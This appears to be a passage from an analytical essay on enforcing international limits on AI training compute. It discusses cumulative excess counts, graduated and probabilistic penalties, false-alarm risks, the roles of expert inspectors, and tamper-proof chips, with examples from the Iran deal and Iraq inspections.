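Cumulative counts deal with a party that uses the band repeatedly. The parties add up its excesses over several years, and a response follows when the total reaches a fixed amount. In the ten-step model, this addresses the weakness of judging each step alone, but only if the parties agree on the response beforehand. Otherwise, when the total reaches 3 units, a government still faces the same choice as before.

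Random errors can also distort the count. If the count includes every measured excess but gives no credit for measurements below the limit, the party that always trains at 90 percent of the limit will appear to exceed it by an average of 3.3 percent a run, or a total of 33 percent after ten runs, without ever having broken it. Giving credit for low measurements removes this effect, but it lets a party build up credit with small runs and use it for one large run. Either way, a party gains by arguing that two runs belong to different models or that an old excess should no longer count.

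A graduated response makes it easier to act on weak evidence. Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe options: asking for clarification, investigating one site closely, using more intrusive inspections, and shutting down some or all of the party's AI computing while the investigation continues. A request for clarification harms the responder by far less than 1 unit, so in the ten-step model it is worth making immediately. Burdensome investigations also give an honest party a reason to keep careful records and avoid causing alarm.

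When the parties publish such a list, a violator can work out in advance whether each step is worth taking. If each small step gains it 1 unit and the listed reply takes away half a unit, it will take every step and accept every reply. The parties can prevent this by making the replies grow with repetition. If the reply to the *n*th excess takes away *n*/2 units, the second step gains nothing and the third loses half a unit. A violator would then try to make its third excess look like somebody else's first, for example by giving the work to another company.

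Baker and colleagues also suggest responding to an ambiguous finding with part of a penalty, or with some probability of the full penalty, to deter a party from combining many ambiguous violations into a significant one. If each of ten steps carries a 20 percent chance of punishment, the violator has an 89 percent chance of at least one penalty. But an innocent party can produce ambiguous findings too. If the parties apply the same 20 percent chance to each estimate above the limit, a country that always trains at 90 percent of the limit has about a 45 percent chance of at least one penalty in ten runs. A government seems unlikely to accept a randomly imposed penalty for something it had not done.

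Baker and colleagues point out that refusing to cooperate can itself count as a violation. Inspectors then have to prove only that they were denied access, not what happened inside a closed building. But an accuser can exploit this rule by demanding access to secret or dangerous places and treating a refusal as proof of guilt. Iran's objection that inspectors could not safely visit bombed sites shows how hard it can be to tell whether a stated reason for refusing is real or an excuse.

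Some agreements have technical experts take the measurements and governments decide how to respond. Under the Iran deal, the IAEA reported the size of the stockpile and the participants decided whether to act. Britain's tax panel has a broader role, giving an opinion on reasonableness as well as on facts. In both systems, the deciding authority has to explain itself if it ignores what the experts found.

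A party that cannot change the finding may try to influence who makes it. When Britain set up its tax panel, Tax Research UK's *The new general anti-abuse rule panel is all from the tax profession* (2013) objected that the members came from private tax firms and the tax departments of large companies. The author, a critic of tax avoidance, expected them to tolerate more of it than the public would. He offered no evidence about how they would decide, but the same difficulty arises in other fields. For example, people who understand AI data centres well enough to inspect them will often have worked for the companies that own them.

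Experts can also differ about the same country. In the years before the 2003 Iraq war, the heads of two UN inspection bodies emphasized Iraq's failures to comply, while the head of the IAEA emphasized its cooperation. Koch and colleagues cannot say whether the officials had different ideas about enforcement or whether Iraq had been more open about its nuclear work than about its other weapons. They recommend choosing inspection chiefs for expertise and dedication rather than to balance nationalities. Rival states may find that hard to accept if it leaves the other side's nationals in charge.

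Separating the two tasks does not make governments act, as the long delay over Iran showed. Koch and colleagues advise governments to decide before signing which violations are likely and how to respond. They admit that a government may not want others to know it is preparing for cheating, but they think that knowledge would help deter cheating. A government can also abandon a private plan without anyone noticing, so the plan does not commit it to act.

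The parties can go further and make a response take effect unless someone stops it. Snapback worked this way, but a participant still had to begin the procedure, and the E3 put that off for years. To remove this delay, the parties would have to make the response start automatically after the technical finding.

False alarms would matter much more under automatic sanctions, because no government could reject a bad estimate before the penalty applied. Suppose inspectors judge the average of ten runs each year, and sanctions follow automatically if it exceeds the limit. A party that always trains at 90 percent of the limit has about a 33 percent chance of facing sanctions at least once in ten years. With a 10 percent tolerance band, the chance falls to about 0.2 percent. If the estimates share an upward bias of 15 percent, however, the chance of sanctions rises to about 13 percent in a single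 year, even with the band.

A rival could also exploit an automatic response. If suspicion alone were enough to shut down a country's data centres during an investigation, a competitor could gain months by raising doubts at the right moment. The parties could require stronger evidence or make the accuser pay for a mistaken shutdown, but either condition would discourage some honest accusations.

Chips could in principle enforce the limit themselves. Baker and colleagues discuss tamper-proof hardware that would not run prohibited work, which would prevent a party from taking even the first small step. Because whoever controlled this hardware could also switch off a rival's lawful AI systems, they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. If the accused state is one of those parties, it can block action against itself, as the United States or China could under MIRI's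 draft, but if it is not, its opponents can agree to switch off its chips.
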